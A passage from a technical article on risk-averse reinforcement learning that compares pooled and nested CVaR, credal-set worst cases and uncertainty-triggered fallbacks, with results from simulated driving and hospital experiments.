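nested CVaR = CVaR at level α_E, across models, of [CVaR at level α_A of the return within each model]

In the earlier example, one of five critics predicts a 50 percent chance of −100 and the other four predict 0. With α_A = 0.1, the nested CVaR at α_E = 1 is −20, the average of all five critics' CVaRs. At α_E = 0.4 it is −50, the average of the worst two, and at α_E = 0.2 it is −100, the worst critic's CVaR. The designer can thus choose any degree of caution between the average and the most pessimistic critic. Once all the critics agree, α_E makes no difference, but α_A still applies to the randomness they all predict.

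Eriksson and colleagues prove that the additive form of risk they consider is the special case α_E = 1. This form averages the models' CVaRs, weighted by each model's probability. An average is never below the CVaR of the same numbers, so the additive form is never more cautious than nesting at the same α_A. The proof depends on their definition of the additive form. Depeweg and colleagues' objective has a separate term for the spread between models, so it does respond to disagreement between them.

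They tested both forms on a simulated motorway with five lanes and ten other cars. The agent had four critics, each trained on a random third of the data. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, with the agent learning as it drove.

| Risk measure within models | Across models | Crashes | Average return | Average return in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 617 | 26.56 | 20.88 |
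| CVaR | Average | 646 | 26.82 | 21.54 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 341 | 27.43 | 24.16 |

The gap between 617 and 646 is well within experimental error, so caution within each model did not measurably reduce crashes. Adding caution across models nearly halved them. This fits a test in which the agent crashes while it is still learning and ignorance is the main danger. The test does not show which setting would matter once the critics agreed.

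SENTINEL is also designed to give less weight to a critic whose predictions lie far from the ensemble's average. This limits the damage from a badly trained critic. But if only one critic has learned from a crash, that critic is the outlier, and the weighting may give too little weight to its prediction of danger.

### Two actions that pooling and nesting rank differently

Suppose an agent has two equally likely models and must choose between actions X and Y, each of which returns either 0 or −100. Under both models, X has an 8 percent chance of the loss. Y has no chance of the loss under one model and a 12 percent chance under the other. The table uses α = 0.2 for the pooled CVaR, and α_A = 0.2 and α_E = 0.5 for the nested one.

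| Action | Chance of loss, model 1 | Chance of loss, model 2 | Pooled CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 8% | −40 | −40 |
| Y | 0% | 12% | −30 | −60 |

In the pool, Y has a 6 percent chance of loss, so its CVaR is −100 × 0.06/0.2 = −30, and the agent chooses Y. With nesting, the agent first computes Y's CVaR in each model, which is 0 in model 1 and −60 in model 2. It then takes the worse half of the two models, which is model 2, so Y's value is −60 and the agent chooses X.

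More data on Y would end the disagreement. If Y's true loss rate is zero, both methods will choose Y, and if it is 12 percent, both will choose X. Until then, the nested agent accepts an overall chance of loss of 8 percent instead of 6 to avoid the possibility of a 12 percent loss rate.

### CVaR under the worst plausible odds

The agent that Löhr and colleagues tested on the hazardous road combines CVaR with a credal set, and it never crashed there. Their rule replaces the ensemble's average with a worst case. In terms of returns, the agent chooses the policy π and the target η that maximise

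η − (1/α) × max over q in Q_β of E_q[(η − Z_π)₊]

Z_π is the return of policy π, and Q_β is the credal set at plausibility level β. A lower β admits more distributions, and at β = 1 only the best-fitting one remains. For each target, the agent finds the distribution q in Q_β that makes the average shortfall largest. With q fixed, this is the optimisation form of CVaR. Because the agent fixes the target before choosing the worst q, the score is never higher than the policy's worst-case CVaR, so any error is on the cautious side.

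The next table applies the rule to the one-in-a-thousand gamble, assuming exactly 10,000 losses in the ten million trials. Declining the gamble has a value of 0.

| α | β | What the agent maximises | After ten wins | After ten million trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Average at the best estimate | 5 | 3.995 |
| 0.1 | 1 | CVaR at the best estimate | 5 | −5.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | Average at the worst plausible odds | −169 | 3.98 |
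| 0.1 | 0.15 | CVaR at the worst plausible odds | −1,000 | −5.25 |

Only the agent in the last row declines in both situations. After ten wins, a loss rate as high as 17 percent is still plausible, so β makes the agent decline even though no loss has been recorded. After ten million trials, the highest plausible rate is about 1.02 in 1,000, so β changes little and the agent declines almost entirely because of α. If the payment is 12 instead of 5, however, the ordinary gains offset the loss enough that the last agent accepts after ten million trials.

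As α approaches 0, the agent considers only the worst outcome that any distribution in the credal set allows. As β approaches 0, every distribution becomes plausible, and the agent prepares for the worst outcome on its list regardless of α.

Löhr and colleagues also tried the rule on a simulated hospital decision. A patient is healthy, has flu or has sepsis, and the program can send the patient home, treat for flu or admit to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. One subgroup of septic patients had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only about 6 of its 120 cases.

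Compared with minimising the average cost at the best estimate, the combined rule reduced the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the overall average only from 1.63 to 1.97. But with a credal set built from an ensemble's predictions instead of from the number of similar patients on record, the same rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at roughly three times the average cost. With 30 of the unusual cases in the data, the two versions performed almost equally well. The benefit of a second setting can thus depend heavily on how the agent measures its ignorance, especially when data are scarce.

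### Limits that trigger a fallback

An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide whether to act on its own judgement at all. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained a simulated truck to cross a road where buildings hide some of the traffic. Their agent has ten critics, each of which learns a full distribution of returns. It calculates two variances for its chosen action:

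- the variance of the returns, after averaging the critics' quantiles, which measures chance
- the variance of the critics' mean returns, which measures ignorance

If both are below their limits, σ_a² and σ_e², the truck takes the action with the highest mean. If either exceeds its limit, the truck stops before the junction. If it is too late to stop there, the truck follows the agent's choice anyway, because braking could leave it standing in the path of other cars.

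The table gives results in dense traffic of the kind used in training. Each row averages five trained agents, with 1,000 crossings each.

| Limit on chance, σ_a | Limit on ignorance, σ_e | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5 | 38.4 |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Tightening the limit on chance until collisions disappeared raised the average crossing time to 71.1 seconds. A looser limit on chance combined with a limit on ignorance also eliminated collisions, with an average crossing time of 48.9 seconds. This is the clearest experimental case for two settings. Hoel and colleagues had seen a related effect in an ensemble without return distributions, where a limit on disagreement prevented some collisions even in familiar traffic. They suggest that the situations that led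 to those collisions were rare in training, so the critics still disagreed about them.

They also tested that simpler ensemble against cars that drove faster than any in training. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions rose sharply as the cars sped up. A tight limit cut collisions almost to zero, but more crossings ran out of time. That trade-off is often right in an unfamiliar situation, since an operator can take over a waiting truck.

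The agent in the table does not optimise CVaR, although its training procedure allows it. In a separate test with sparse traffic, Hoel and colleagues trained a single critic on CVaR at α = 0.5. Compared with a critic trained on the average return, collisions fell from 10.8 to 0.1 percent, and the crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. Both critics had learned that a hidden car might appear, but driving through at full speed gave a higher average return, so only the agent trained on CVaR slowed down early enough to stop.

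The limit on chance is less reliable for rarer collisions because evenly spaced quantiles can miss them. The agent computes the variance from 32 quantiles, the lowest at about the 3 percent level, so a collision with a probability of 1 percent may not add to the variance.

### The dispute over one setting or two

When all the models agree, pooling and nesting give the same value at the same CVaR level. The dispute is therefore about how an agent should act while its models disagree, and how much it should give up to avoid unknown odds.

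One argument for a single setting is that a patient harmed because the agent was ignorant is no better off than one harmed by bad luck. If the agent's probabilities for its models are right, the pooled chance of loss is the one that matters, and action Y is safer than X. Over 100 unrelated decisions of this kind, an agent that pools would suffer about 6 losses and one that nests about 8. A single setting is also simpler.

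The calculation changes if the agent must make the same choice 100 times. Whichever model is right about Y is then right every time, so Y causes either no losses or about 12, while X causes about 8. In the worst fifth of cases, Y averages about 15 losses and X about 12, so X is now the cautious choice.

These figures come from a single CVaR applied to the total over all 100 decisions, so a single setting can handle persistent ignorance if the agent judges the whole run. They don't show that ignorance needs its own, more severe setting. If the agent can change actions between decisions, it can start with Y and switch to X after the first loss, which rules out the model in which Y is safe. Starting with the unknown action is then better than avoiding it, unless the first loss is fatal.

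Löhr and colleagues argue that the two worst cases have different sources and so need separate settings. CVaR gives more weight to bad outcomes within a distribution, whereas a credal set includes other distributions that could have produced the data. More data should shrink the credal set but leave the aversion to bad outcomes unchanged. With separate settings, a designer can require strong caution about unfamiliar actions without making the agent overly cautious about well-understood risks.

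Pooling partly meets this demand, because the share of the deduction that comes from disagreement shrinks as the models converge. But it doesn't let the designer decide how much weight that share gets before then. This matters most when the ensemble is overconfident, because the pooled chance of loss is then wrong and the argument from the victim's point of view no longer holds.

Another complaint is that pooling hides which kind of uncertainty is causing a low CVaR, so an operator who sees only the CVaR doesn't know whether to collect more data or choose another route. That is a good reason to measure the two uncertainties separately, but it doesn't settle how the agent should decide. An agent can act on the pooled CVaR and still report how much of the spread comes from disagreement.

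Using two settings also requires a reliable way to split the uncertainty, and the split can depend on the method. Depeweg and colleagues compared several ways of fitting the same kind of network to the same data. Their preferred method gave a split close to that of a slower method regarded as the gold standard, but other common approximations did not. If an approximation misclassifies ignorance as chance, the agent will apply the wrong setting and stay too cautious or too bold. A pooled measure is less exposed to this error because it depends on the combined distribution, not on how the agent divides it.

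The extra setting also adds tuning work. Five candidate values for each of two settings make 25 combinations, and the best combination for one system may be poor for another, as happened with the industrial simulator and the wind turbine. The same setting can also mean different things in different tasks. Löhr and colleagues used β = 0.15 on the hazardous road, which corresponds to roughly 95 percent confidence about a single crash probability, and β = 0.95 in the hospital simulation, where the program counts similar patients instead of repeated trials. Even with a simulator in which collisions were harmless, Hoel and colleagues chose their training settings by an informal search because a systematic one would have taken too much computation.
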